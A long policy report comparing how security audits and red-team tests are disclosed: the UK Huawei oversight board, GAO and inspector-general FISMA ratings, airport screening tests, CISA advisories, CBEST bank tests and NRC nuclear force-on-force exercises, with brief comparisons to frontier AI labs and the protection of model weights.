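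The reports' content is the best evidence that neither Huawei nor officials determined to defend their policy had captured the board. A captured board would probably not have published the 2019 findings. The board's members, including Huawei executives, also agreed the reports from 2018 to 2021 unanimously. Huawei's agreement to such damaging conclusions is strong evidence that they were accurate, but weaker evidence that the board left out nothing worse.

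### Slow repairs

Huawei was slow to change even though the reports named it. In 2010, GCHQ's security arm first demanded proper version control for code and build tools. Huawei rejected a 2016 report by the centre on continuing faults in this area. By 2019 the NCSC had concluded that the faults were real and present across the company's product lines.

In autumn 2018 the board asked for a credible plan to repair one product, the 4G base station. Huawei received a deadline in October, a one-week extension and then another four weeks, but at the end the NCSC still saw no substantive progress.

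Replacing the ageing operating system was also slow. Work in the networks began eighteen months after the NCSC identified the problem. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, and a further 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter still to do. Engineers often had to visit the equipment in person, and the HCSEC Oversight Board called the progress remarkable for a pandemic year.

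The public reports may have helped, but officials and operators were also pressing Huawei in private, so nobody can say how much the publicity achieved. Huawei became better at fixing specific faults the centre pointed out, but was much slower to change the engineering practices that produced them. When it patched the critical flaws in its broadband equipment in 2019, it added a command that could switch off other protections. The HCSEC Oversight Board cited this as evidence that the company's engineering was still deficient. To the NCSC's knowledge, nobody had exploited the centre's findings against British networks.

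### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

On 28 January 2020, after two years of limited assurance, the government announced conditions under which operators could keep using suppliers it considered high-risk, so the reports did not lead directly to a ban. For Huawei, the conditions included the centre's continued work.

In May the United States tightened its export controls on products made abroad with American technology, which threatened Huawei's supply of components. On 14 July the British government announced that Huawei equipment would be removed from the country's 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it feared that, under the American rules, neither it nor the centre could provide sufficient assurance about those products. In its 2020 report, the board wrote that it had no input into that year's decisions.

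The stated reason for the new policy was a change in American rules. Huawei's engineering had not suddenly become worse between January and July. The board's work still affected how officials understood the problem. It had shown that Britain could manage Huawei's poor engineering only because the centre knew the existing products in detail. Huawei was already replacing American components in late 2019, and the centre expected the new hardware to take much more effort to analyse. The centre also had trouble obtaining some testing tools, because it belonged to Huawei's British company, which the United States had put on an export blacklist.

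Ministers may also have had diplomatic reasons, which the board's reports do not discuss. The reports support a more limited conclusion, that ministers were willing to keep Huawei through two years of published criticism but not after a change in American law.

### The last report

In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the American blacklist. Huawei still owned it indirectly.

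The HCSEC Oversight Board published its seventh report, apparently its last, in June 2021. The report dropped the phrase "limited assurance" and gave no other overall rating. The board praised Huawei's repairs but saw "no overall improvement" towards the quality that the NCSC expected. It looked forward to better assurance under a telecommunications security bill that became law that November. It also disclosed that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC examined, which the board considered vital.

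The 2021 report left out the detailed technical section behind the earlier ratings. It listed code quality and version control among subjects the board had raised with Huawei "in previous years", but did not describe their current state. Someone comparing the 2020 and 2021 reports could not tell whether the board had become more confident or had only stopped rating its confidence. The annual reports then ended, although operators had until 2027 to remove the last Huawei equipment from their 5G networks.

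## Federal auditors' public reports on sensitive systems

The British board that monitored Huawei wrote for publication from the start, but American auditors of government systems usually begin with material they may not publish, then work out how much of a finding they can report without it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, audits agencies across the executive branch. Each large department also has an inspector general, an internal watchdog who reports both to the head of the department and to Congress.

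### How a restricted report becomes a public one

GAO's auditors can read classified records, but the agency under audit decides which details the public may see. The agency's reviewers mark passages in the report as classified or as controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. GAO can then remove those passages and publish the rest. A GAO official told the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2015) that the office usually tried to issue such public versions.

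When GAO can't publish a version of a report, outsiders can normally still learn that the report exists. GAO's *Restricted Reports* is a public list of the classified and controlled reports it has issued since 30 September 2014, whose numbers end in C or SU. The list leaves out reports that focus mainly on an intelligence agency, which the official expected to number fewer than a handful a year.

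The professional rules for government auditors are stricter than the tearline rules for intelligence reports. GAO's *Reporting Confidential or Sensitive Information* requires auditors to disclose any omission and explain why they made it. They should also consider whether the omission could distort the results or conceal improper practices, and reword the report if readers might otherwise draw the wrong conclusion.

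For example, when GAO audited Navy shipbuilding contracts, the Pentagon's security reviewers asked it to delete the cost overruns on two littoral combat ships, a class of small warship. GAO left the figures out but told readers that the Defense Department considered them sensitive and that both ships had cost more than their targets, according to WorkBoat's *Citing sensitivity, Pentagon axes LCS cost overrun data*. GAO published cost increases of 4% to 45% for other types of ship, and it is hard to see why a foreign navy would learn more from the two missing figures than from those.

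In 2023 GAO reported doubts about the construction schedule for Columbia-class submarines, and the Pentagon marked much of the report as controlled information. GAO said it was still considering a public version but worried that it "might not appropriately highlight GAO's findings", according to The Day's *Pentagon muzzles GAO's doubts about Columbia class submarine construction schedule* (2023). An agency that dislikes an audit can therefore lawfully limit what the public learns from it. The Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, was already investigating whether staff overused the label.

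### Hacked weapons without names

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, published in October 2018, gives a much fuller account of a sensitive subject. Auditors reviewed the results of security tests that Defense Department teams had run on new weapons between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials from nine major weapons programmes. In nearly all the systems that had gone through operational testing, the test teams had found weaknesses that could stop a weapon from doing its job. The department was planning to spend about $1.66 trillion on its weapons portfolio.

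The report gives many examples from security tests. One team of two people got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third made a message appear on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Others copied, changed or deleted data, and one team downloaded 100 gigabytes. In some tests, just scanning a system, which takes little skill, caused parts of it to shut down, and one team had to stop for safety reasons.

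Operators often didn't notice the test teams. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity easy to notice. When testers rebooted one system, its operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system's alarm correctly detected the intruders, but people had stopped looking at it because it was always red.

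One programme had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in a previous assessment, and the testers used the same weaknesses to take control again. Officials said they had a solution but hadn't put it in place, and blamed contractor error.

GAO sensibly qualified its most quotable figure, the nine seconds it took to break one password. A defence test official had told the auditors that the time needed to break a password is a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy could spend months or years trying. GAO included the figure only to show how easy that particular break-in had been.

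The test teams had far less time than a foreign intelligence service would. Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Teams mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill, and some could not test every part of a system. One weapon relied on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers had no permission to attack. GAO concluded that the department probably knew of only a fraction of its weaknesses.

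Many programme officials nevertheless believed that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never been tested. They cited the security controls they had installed. Some objected that the testers had more information and access than a real enemy would. Test organisations and NSA officials replied that the extra access made up for limits on time and money that no enemy would face. Their argument was stronger, at least for the most capable attackers, who can acquire inside knowledge slowly.

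GAO did not name any weapons in the report. It explained that it had left out details of vulnerabilities, the programme offices it had visited and the assessments it had read to keep the report unclassified. It was sometimes deliberately vague, and it illustrated some points with fictitious weapons. The Defense Department reviewed the text and cleared it for release, and GAO promised Congress a classified briefing.

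The drawback of this method is that readers get no count behind "nearly all" and can't tell whether the nine-second password and the always-red alarm belonged to one weapon or two. GAO warned that each example was unique to its system and that engineers might have repaired some weaknesses before the weapon entered service. Still, readers have good reason to trust the general finding. The Pentagon's own testing office wrote in its 2017 annual report that tests consistently uncovered weaknesses of this kind, and an advisory board reached a similar conclusion about the department's computer networks in 2013.

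Anonymity worked because the Pentagon had so many weapons programmes that readers could not easily tell which one a finding described. It would protect very little in a report on frontier AI developers, where readers would have only three or four companies to guess from.

### Scoring an agency's security

Inspectors general have to name the organisation, because each audits a particular one. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires an independent evaluation of every federal agency's information security each year. The agency's inspector general does the evaluation or hires an accounting firm to do it. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and a council of inspectors general agree on the questions, which appear in *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. In March 2026 OMB and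 the council told evaluators to use the same questions again for fiscal 2026, which ended that September.

Each question, or metric, produces a rating on a five-level scale of maturity.

| Level | Name | What the evaluator finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ad hoc | No formal policies; staff react to events |
| 2 | Defined | Written policies that staff don't follow consistently |
| 3 | Consistently implemented | Staff follow the policies, but nobody measures properly whether they work |
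| 4 | Managed and measurable | The agency measures how well its policies work and adjusts them |
| 5 | Optimized | Policies are routine throughout the agency and change regularly with the threat |

OMB considers Level 4 or above effective. The metrics fall under six security functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Twenty core metrics recur every year, and five supplemental ones currently cover subjects such as governance and data inventories.

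Until fiscal 2023, evaluators rated a group of metrics at its most common level. They now average the levels. Suppose the five core metrics under "identify" score 4, 4, 3, 3 and 4. The old rule would have produced Level 4, while the new one produces 3.6, which evaluators don't automatically round. The inspector general has to decide whether 3.6 is good enough, considering the agency's mission, its tolerance for risk, recent incidents and the results of any other tests. OMB wants the core metrics to count most.

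That leaves plenty of room for judgement. In CISA's example, an imaginary agency passes on "identify" with a score of 3.6 but fails on "recover" with 3.4.

Two evaluations for fiscal 2026 show how the rule works in practice. RMA Associates, an accounting firm, examined the Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council, a small agency that spends penalty money from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The firm's scores appear in *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), from the Treasury's office of inspector general (OIG). TIGTA, the inspector general for tax administration, rated the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and its scores come from ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Rates IRS Cybersecurity Not Effective for FY 2026*.

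| Function | Main subject | Gulf Coast council, core score | IRS, core score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Responsibilities and suppliers | 4.00 | 4.0 |
| Identify | Knowing what systems and data exist | 3.80 | 3.0 |
| Protect | Access, configuration, data and training | 4.13 | 2.6 |
| Detect | Continuous monitoring | 4.00 | 3.0 |
| Respond | Handling incidents | 3.50 | 4.0 |
| Recover | Contingency plans | 3.50 | 4.0 |
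| Average | | 3.82 | 3.43 |
| Verdict | | Effective | Not effective |

The council's core metrics averaged 3.82 across the six functions (22.93 ÷ 6), and its supplemental metrics averaged 4.22. RMA reported an overall maturity of 4 and judged all six functions effective, including the three that scored below 4, which was within its discretion. The IRS averaged 3.43 (20.6 ÷ 6), less than half a point lower, but it fell short on three functions, and TIGTA judged its programme as a whole not effective.

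The two agencies received similar scores but have vastly different things to protect. The council has no network servers, only laptops that connect through a leased wireless service. The IRS collected nearly $5.3 trillion in gross taxes in fiscal 2025 and holds the financial details of most American households. A reader who learned only that the council's programme was effective and the IRS's was not might think the council had stronger defences.

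The maturity scale also doesn't specify attackers, whereas RAND's security levels describe whom a defence should stop. Level 4 on the maturity scale describes an organisation that measures its own work and corrects it. Such an organisation is probably harder to steal from, but the rating doesn't estimate how hard theft would be.

The detailed findings are often more useful than the ratings. TIGTA gave the IRS the highest possible mark for handling incidents, yet six of the seven systems it sampled still had critical weaknesses more than 30 days after the IRS should have started fixing them. Williams Adley, the accounting firm that audited the Education Department for fiscal 2025, rated the department effective, with nine of ten subject areas at Level 4 or higher, but it also listed sixteen problems.

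### The results, and the agencies missing from them

Inspectors general have rated most large civilian agencies' information security programs ineffective. GAO reported that seven of 23 were rated effective for fiscal 2020, and that the share had stayed between 22% and 30% since 2017. FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation 'Mostly Ineffective'* gives the number as five for 2021 and eight for 2022. GAO published each agency's rating by name, so voters could at least see which departments had failed.

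More recent results are mixed. For fiscal 2025, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reported that its contractor, Ernst & Young, had rated the department not effective for the sixth year in a row. HUD OIG put the housing department at Level 3, with 3.13 on the core metrics. The nuclear regulator, NRC, reported that it passed. For fiscal 2026, the Small Business Administration reached Level 3, according to MeriTalk's *SBA OIG Finds Cyber Risk Tracking Gaps; Agency Plans Fixes*. The Peace Corps remained at Level 2, according to MeriTalk's *Peace Corps IG Finds Cyber Weaknesses in 9 of 10 Security Domains*.

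The public has a much harder time tracking security at agencies with the most sensitive systems. *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (Young, 2025), which gives agencies OMB's FISMA instructions, does not apply to national security systems. Under FISMA, evaluations of the intelligence agencies' systems go to Congress only through its oversight committees. GAO left the Defense Department out of its analysis of performance data because the department classifies the figures, according to the summary reposted by OrangeSlices AI.

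In July 2026 the inspector general of that department, now called the Department of War, did publish some recommendations from its fiscal 2025 review. But DoW OIG's *The DoW's FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) warns that the results do not represent the department's overall rating. The warning meets the auditors' duty to disclose an omission, but readers still don't know the rating.

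The public can therefore look up security grades for the Peace Corps and an oil-spill council, but not how well the NSA protects its hacking tools. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a low grade would encourage foreign intelligence services to try harder to break in. But it means the American precedent for publishing security grades covers almost none of the organisations that foreign spies most want to steal from, and an AI lab with valuable weights is more like those organisations than like the Peace Corps.

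### Do bad ratings come before breaches?

In November 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the government's staff records, publicly reported that 11 of the agency's 47 major systems lacked a valid security authorisation. The auditors advised the director to consider shutting those systems down, but the agency kept them running. Hackers were already inside the network. According to GAO's weapons report, they were there for at least 14 months and took the personnel files of 4.2 million employees, security-clearance information on 21 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. The public warning was accurate and specific, but it led to too little change.

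The SolarWinds breach doesn't show that ratings predict breaches, because so many agencies had failing ratings that almost any set of victims would make them look predictive. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. Anne Neuberger, then leading the White House response, said they had compromised nine federal agencies. Sixteen of the 23 large civilian agencies had failing ratings for that year, so nine agencies picked at random from those 23 would include about six with failing ratings.

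A proper test would compare how often hackers breach agencies with good and bad ratings, adjusting for each agency's size and attractiveness as a target. Some of the data is public in OMB's *FY23 FISMA Report* (2024), which contains both the independent assessments and a list of the year's major incidents. But there were only 11 major incidents in fiscal 2023 (Government Executive, *Feds saw more cyberattacks but better detection last year, FISMA report says*, 2024), which is too few to support much of a comparison.

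The far larger total of 32,211 reported incidents could mislead in a different way, by making good security look bad. A well-run agency may report more incidents than a careless one simply because it notices more of them. The total rose by almost 10% in a year when agencies also became better at spotting attacks.

The inspectors general's council, CIGIE (2024), used government-wide data for fiscal 2020 to 2023 to test statistically whether an agency's scores on individual functions predict its overall rating. A strong relationship would be unsurprising, since the overall rating comes largely from those scores, and it would not show whether highly rated agencies keep hackers out. Agencies and inspectors general have told GAO that some of the metrics are not useful.

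Auditors can avoid this problem by checking compliance directly. In September 2026, the homeland security inspector general reported that more than three-quarters of civilian agencies had missed a CISA deadline for securing their cloud services, and that CISA lacked the power to make them comply (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). The same month, GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that only seven of 22 agencies had fully met the requirements for an inventory of their networked devices. These figures cover less than a maturity rating does, but readers know exactly what the auditors counted.

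Every rating also describes security at a particular time. The Department of Veterans Affairs rejected its failing fiscal 2025 audit partly because it "captured a snapshot in time", according to FedScoop's *VA fails watchdog FISMA audit on IT security, but agency disagrees*. That is a fair point about any audit, but agencies' own monitoring can be much less continuous than they suggest. At the Small Business Administration, one system that should have had a security assessment every year had none from March 2022 to June 2026.

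### Secret tests at the airport

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has tested airport checkpoints by sending people through them with banned items. The results are classified because publishing the failure rate might encourage attackers, and describing the methods would help them.

On 1 June 2015 ABC News reported the results of one series of tests, in which undercover testers carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate of about 96%. In one test, a man set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

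Jeh Johnson, the Secretary of Homeland Security, reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) that day. He had already ordered changes after hearing the inspector general's early findings in private, including retraining for every screener, revised procedures and new tests of the scanning machines. Peter Neffenger, who took over the agency in July, also cut back a programme that had sent passengers without background checks through faster, lighter screening. The private findings had led to changes, but the agency's leader lost his post only when the number became public.

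The inspector general's official summary appeared that autumn. It was short and withheld the number of tests, the names of the airports and the results. In November the inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that the failures involved technology, procedures and human error, and that results had been consistent at every airport his staff tested. His testimony was more candid than the summary, but someone who had missed the ABC story could not have told from it whether the failure rate was 20% or 96%.

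Roth's office ran another round of tests in 2017. Its public summary listed weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, but again gave no failure rate. ABC News then reported from unnamed sources that the rate was around 80%. If both leaked figures are right, screening had improved after two years of reform, but screeners still failed most of the tests. The public could not have learned this from the official summaries, which used similar language in both years.

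There is a real argument for secrecy, since publishing the failure rate could encourage someone planning to smuggle a weapon, and the belief that screening works may deter some attackers even when it doesn't work very well. But publishing the number of failures, 67, would not have shown anyone how to defeat a scanner. Publishing the pat-down story was riskier, and the inspector general could have released the number without it. By withholding both, officials also protected themselves from the pressure that followed the leak.

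The summary and the leak also lacked the context needed to interpret the failure rate. The 96% figure means that the checkpoints could not reliably stop people who had thought about how to beat them. It is not an estimate of how many real weapons get through, because the testers chose their methods and their 70 attempts were not a random sample of real smuggling attempts.

### Auditors the President can dismiss

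All of this depends on auditors being willing to publish bad news. An inspector general's office is part of the agency it audits, but Congress funds it separately to protect its independence, according to the website of the EPA's inspector general. The President can remove the inspectors general he appoints, but by law he must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed reason.

On the night of 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email without doing either. They included Storch at the Pentagon and the inspectors general for health, housing, veterans' affairs and small business. In February he also dismissed Paul Martin, the inspector general for the foreign aid agency USAID, a day after Martin's office warned that cuts had left the agency barely able to monitor its aid. Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled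 that the dismissals were illegal but declined to reinstate the officials, because the President could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later.

That autumn the White House also withheld money from the inspectors general's council, and the website that hosts many of their reports went offline for a time.

Inspectors general kept publishing unfavourable security ratings. The health, housing and small business offices all lost their inspectors general in January 2025, and later rated their agencies below Level 4. Cheryl Mason, a former adviser to the Veterans Affairs secretary, became that department's inspector general, but her office still published the failing audit that the department rejected. TIGTA failed the IRS in September 2026. It had already reported that summer that departed staff still had access to sensitive systems, according to FedScoop's *Despite upgrades, IRS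 cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says*.

This is encouraging, but FISMA ratings are an easy test of independence. The law requires one every year, the questions are the same for every agency, and outside accounting firms do much of the work. An intimidated inspector general could more easily avoid trouble by never starting a covert test that no law requires, and the public would not know to expect a report. The airport tests were the inspector general's own choice, and an unannounced test of an AI lab probably would be too.

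GAO has somewhat better protection. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them, by impeachment or by a joint resolution, which normally needs the President's signature. However, Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and the President chooses a successor, with the Senate's consent, after a congressional commission recommends candidates. GAO also needs the audited agency's clearance to publish anything drawn from classified records, so even an independent Comptroller General could be unable to publish findings about a secret system.

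## Government test attacks on private companies

Inspectors general mostly test the government's own systems, but frontier AI developers are private companies. In some industries, authorities arrange mock attacks on private operators and publish some information about the results. CISA's red team breaks into the networks of organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as water utilities, at their request. In Britain, the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee simulated hacking of banks and insurers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has mock commandos raid American nuclear power plants, and the owners must take part.

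None of these authorities tells the public which operators failed a test. They differ widely in what else they release. Material that helps a bank's security team can be useless to someone who lives near a reactor and wants to know whether it is safe.

### CISA's anonymous hosts

CISA writes its red-team advisories for network defenders. In 2022 its testers broke into a large organisation with several sites. According to CISA (2023), they gained lasting access to the network, moved between sites and reached systems next to the organisation's most sensitive ones. A multi-factor login prompt kept them out of one sensitive system, and they ran out of time to carry out a workable plan to enter another. CISA credited the organisation with a "mature cyber posture". Federal auditors also grade agencies on maturity, and this case illustrates how far skilled attackers can get into an organisation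 that manages its security well.

CISA published *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* in November 2024, after testing another unnamed organisation. The testers took over a server that controls access across the network and a screen that staff use to oversee industrial equipment. CISA described their route in detail, and how the defenders responded. According to HSToday's *CISA's Red Team Assessment*, the weaknesses lay in technical controls, staff training and decisions about which risks to deal with.

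CISA does roughly the opposite of the Huawei board, which named the company but disclosed little about where its flaws were. CISA can publish the full attack path because readers don't know whose network it attacked. As with the Pentagon's weapons, there are too many possible organizations for readers to be sure which one it was. CISA marked the 2023 advisory for unlimited distribution, a label meant for information with little or no foreseeable risk of misuse.

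The private organisations in these advisories had asked CISA to test them, and CISA released the November 2024 advisory "in coordination with the assessed organization". These terms probably encourage companies to volunteer, since they can learn about their weaknesses without public embarrassment. But the advisories cover only organisations that volunteered, and a company that expects to do badly may never ask to be tested.

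CISA's tests of federal agencies are tougher. In early 2023 it ran a test attack on one without notice, imitating a foreign state's hackers for a long period before it began working with the agency's defenders. CISA also left this agency's name out of its advisory.

The most recent advisory, from August 2026, is more informative because it compares two organisations, which CISA tested at the same time with nearly identical methods. One was in the government services sector and the other was a water utility, according to *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) by WaterISAC, the water industry's body for sharing security information. The utility's security staff stopped the intrusion within minutes, and CISA then continued the test on the assumption that an attacker had already got in. The other organisation's staff received alerts but largely let the attack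 continue, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. They learned of the breach only when CISA told them, as Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*.

The testers eventually took full control of both networks and reached sensitive systems. WaterISAC called the results encouraging, which is fair to the utility's staff, who did their job quickly. The utility's customers might be less encouraged, since the inner defences failed once the testers had a foothold. The methods were nearly the same, so the different responses are evidence about the defenders. A security manager elsewhere could learn a lot from the comparison, but the customers can't tell that the advisory is about their own water supply.

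CISA's capacity for this work is uncertain. In February 2025 it ended red-team contracts as part of cost-cutting by the Department of Government Efficiency. Tech Newsday's *CISA Red Team Terminations Raise Concern Over U.S. Cybersecurity* (2025) reports, based on one tester's account, that over 100 people lost work. CISA denied that it had "laid off" its red team and said it had only terminated contracts. A spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that the team "remains fully operational". Both accounts can be true, because contractors are not employees. FedTech's *Choosing the Right Red Team Partner* (2025) reports that federal agencies were looking for other testers by August 2025.

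The 2026 advisory shows that the team still produces work, but its current size does not appear to be public. Security Management's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes* reports that almost all the staff of CISA's Stakeholder Engagement Division have also lost their jobs. That may affect tests that depend on companies trusting the agency enough to invite it in.

### Pooled lessons from Britain's banks

CBEST, the British scheme for financial firms, began in 2014. In its "threat-led" tests, testers imitate the kinds of attacker a firm is likely to face instead of working through a standard list of checks. The Bank of England runs the scheme with the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. It covers firms whose failure could endanger the financial system, as well as the infrastructure that connects those firms.

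A firm uses its own results to find and fix weaknesses, and each year the regulators publish a report on the lessons from recent tests. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* combines findings from banks, insurers, asset managers and infrastructure operators, with a contribution from the NCSC, which also oversaw the work on Huawei. The regulators published it in January 2026, and it added no new requirements, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026).

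The advice was basic. Firms should install security updates, configure important software safely, protect passwords, divide up their networks and detect intruders early. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* notes that firms still had "insufficiently hardened or unpatched systems" even though they could look up publicly known flaws. The regulators had made much the same point before, and the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* again stressed "cyber hygiene", the routine practices that prevent many common incidents.

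The same themes could recur because firms ignore the reports, because each year's tests cover different firms, or because good testers nearly always find some basic protection that a firm has neglected. The recurrence alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so it is weak evidence about whether British banks are becoming harder to hack.

The report is more useful inside a firm than to a customer choosing between two banks, who learns nothing about either. The regulators suggest that boards use it to question the managers responsible for security, and a director who isn't an engineer could reasonably ask whether the bank has the weaknesses that testers keep finding elsewhere. European Union authorities go further and attest that a particular bank has completed a test, chiefly so that other regulators will accept the test.

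### Raids on nuclear plants

The NRC's programme comes closest to a test whose results could reassure the public. Its "force-on-force" exercises began in 1991. Each plant originally faced one about every eight years, but the interval fell to three years after the September 11 attacks, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Congress wrote the three-year cycle into a law that also requires the NRC to simulate the "design-basis threat" as far as practicable and to limit conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

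The design-basis threat is the NRC's definition of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their equipment and tactics. Like RAND's security levels, it specifies whom defences should stop. Someone who reads that a plant passed therefore knows what kind of attacker it was tested against, and that the test did not cover stronger ones.

In the NRC's 2025 inspections, its staff first spent a week at the plant, touring it and rehearsing attacks on a model. Serving members of the U.S. Special Operations Command helped them develop scenarios. The plant's operator then had about two weeks to object to anything it considered unrealistic. In the final week, mock attackers tried to reach a "target set" and simulate destroying it. A target set is a group of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. Both sides used simulated weapons, and a separate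 guard force protected the plant throughout.

Guards at two factories that handle weapons-usable nuclear material, in Virginia and Tennessee, must also stop attackers from stealing it, which is the closer parallel to the theft of model weights. The NRC ran one such inspection in 2025.

The nuclear industry manages the two teams of mock attackers. Its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, runs one, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra run the other. To limit the conflict of interest, the NRC and the special operations advisers supervise the attackers. The NRC also supplies the laser equipment that simulates gunfire, and it has traditionally written the scenarios with little input from the plants.

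The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the 2025 results for 17 nuclear plants and one of the two factories.

| Outcome | Exercises | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 30 | The guards protected the target set |
| Marginal | 1 | The attackers destroyed part of the target set |
| Ineffective | 2 | The attackers defeated the defences of the target set |
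| Indeterminate | 0 | Something distorted the exercise too much to judge it |
| Cancelled | 3 | Bad weather or the government shutdown intervened |

Guards failed outright in two of the 33 completed exercises, or about 6%. The NRC has recorded eight ineffective exercises since 2018, with no more than two in any year, which is too few to identify a trend.

Homeland security officials withheld this kind of figure about airport checkpoints. The NRC may find it easier to publish because 6% sounds much better than 96%. The two figures aren't comparable, though, because airport screeners didn't know the testers were coming, while a nuclear plant had weeks to prepare and could dispute the scenario. The NRC's figure measures how well guards perform when they expect a raid, and they might do worse when they don't.

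The NRC's wider inspection results show 64 security findings in 2025, 48% fewer than the year before. The agency attributes much of the fall to fewer problems in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, but also cites its own change of approach. From June its inspectors examined only the minimum sample that the rules required, and the shutdown stopped routine inspections for six weeks. Some of the fall may therefore reflect less inspection. Cybersecurity still accounted for 41 of the 61 findings at power plants.

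### What a neighbour can find out

By law, the NRC must report to two congressional committees every year, in classified and unclassified form. But in the cover letter to the report for 2025, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, wrote that there was nothing classified to include. The NRC put additional details about inspection findings and exercises in a separate enclosure, marked it "Official Use Only", and asked the committees to show it only to people who needed it. Because the enclosure isn't classified, the procedures for requesting declassification don't apply to it.

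The public part names almost no plants in connection with the exercises. It does name River Bend, because the shutdown and an unplanned outage delayed that plant's inspection until 2026.

A neighbour can look up some security information by plant on the NRC's website. The NRC grades findings by colour, from Green for "very low" significance up to Red, and discloses whether a plant's security findings are Green or worse. It withholds the details of the worse ones so that attackers can't learn about the plant's vulnerabilities. But from 2018 to 2025 the NRC graded every ineffective exercise Green, so a plant whose guards had lost to the mock attackers would look the same as one with a minor lapse in its procedures.

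The NRC has a sound reason not to describe how the attackers won, but the case for withholding the plant's name is less obvious. If the NRC published the names of the plants that passed, readers could work out which had failed, so it can't reassure some neighbours without alarming others. It could wait to name a plant that failed until the plant had corrected the problem, as the Huawei board did with some critical flaws. The NRC already requires temporary measures, such as extra armed guards, until the problem is corrected.

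But a plant can change its guards' tactics more easily than its layout, so an attacker might still learn from an old failure which site was hard to defend. Publishing the plants' names after a few years would be a reasonable compromise, although the public would learn more about a plant's past security than its current security.

### The end of pass and fail

The public may soon lose the national count as well. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff proposed to stop calling exercises effective or ineffective. A failed exercise would no longer count as a finding by itself, though inspectors would still document weaknesses and check that the plant corrected them. The staff acknowledged that the annual report would need a new format because it would have no formal outcomes to report.

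The commissioners approved this change in April 2026. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that the labels had made both sides care too much about who won, and that they would learn more without the labels. The problem seems real, since the staff had described disputes over how to plan the scenarios. The staff also warned that the change might appear to reduce accountability for fixing weaknesses.

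In July 2025, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to stop leading the exercises. NRC staff instead proposed two exercises at each inspection, with plants allowed to write the scenarios subject to the NRC's approval. The commissioners went further than the staff had recommended. In *Staff Requirements* (2026), they directed the agency to stop leading the exercises after the current cycle ends in 2028 and to observe a single exercise that each plant runs itself.

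The NRC staff's own background paper contains the best argument for keeping the NRC in charge of the exercises. The staff wrote that exercises still reveal weaknesses that don't show up in a plant's security documents, and that inspectors still find failures at plants that have been through several earlier rounds. They also wrote that the exercises plants conduct themselves don't include supervised attackers, standard equipment or independent scenarios. Having plants run the exercises instead would therefore remove the main safeguards against a conflict of interest unless the NRC designs new ones. The NRC has until June 2028 to produce a transition plan.

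Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, called the planned exercises "a stage-managed event" and compared them to professional wrestling. He argued in the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that the arrangement violates the law's requirement to limit conflicts of interest. The NRC told Reuters that changing the exercises from pass-or-fail tests to training "significantly reduced" such concerns and that independent oversight would continue (Gardner, 2026).

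The NRC has a point, since a plant has little reason to rig a test that it can't fail. The commissioners told the agency to adjust its oversight promptly if plants' performance declined significantly. Without a yearly number of failures, though, the public will find such a decline much harder to spot.

Other changes make future exercises harder to compare with past ones. The industry is developing a scoring method that would cap how many features of the design-basis threat a single scenario can include. NRC staff expect the cap to keep scenarios reasonable for private guards, but they conceded that the exercises could appear to no longer test the full threat. The staff also plan to stop acting out some tactics that are difficult to simulate fairly. Even if the NRC published a failure rate in 2027, a drop from earlier years might reflect easier exercises.

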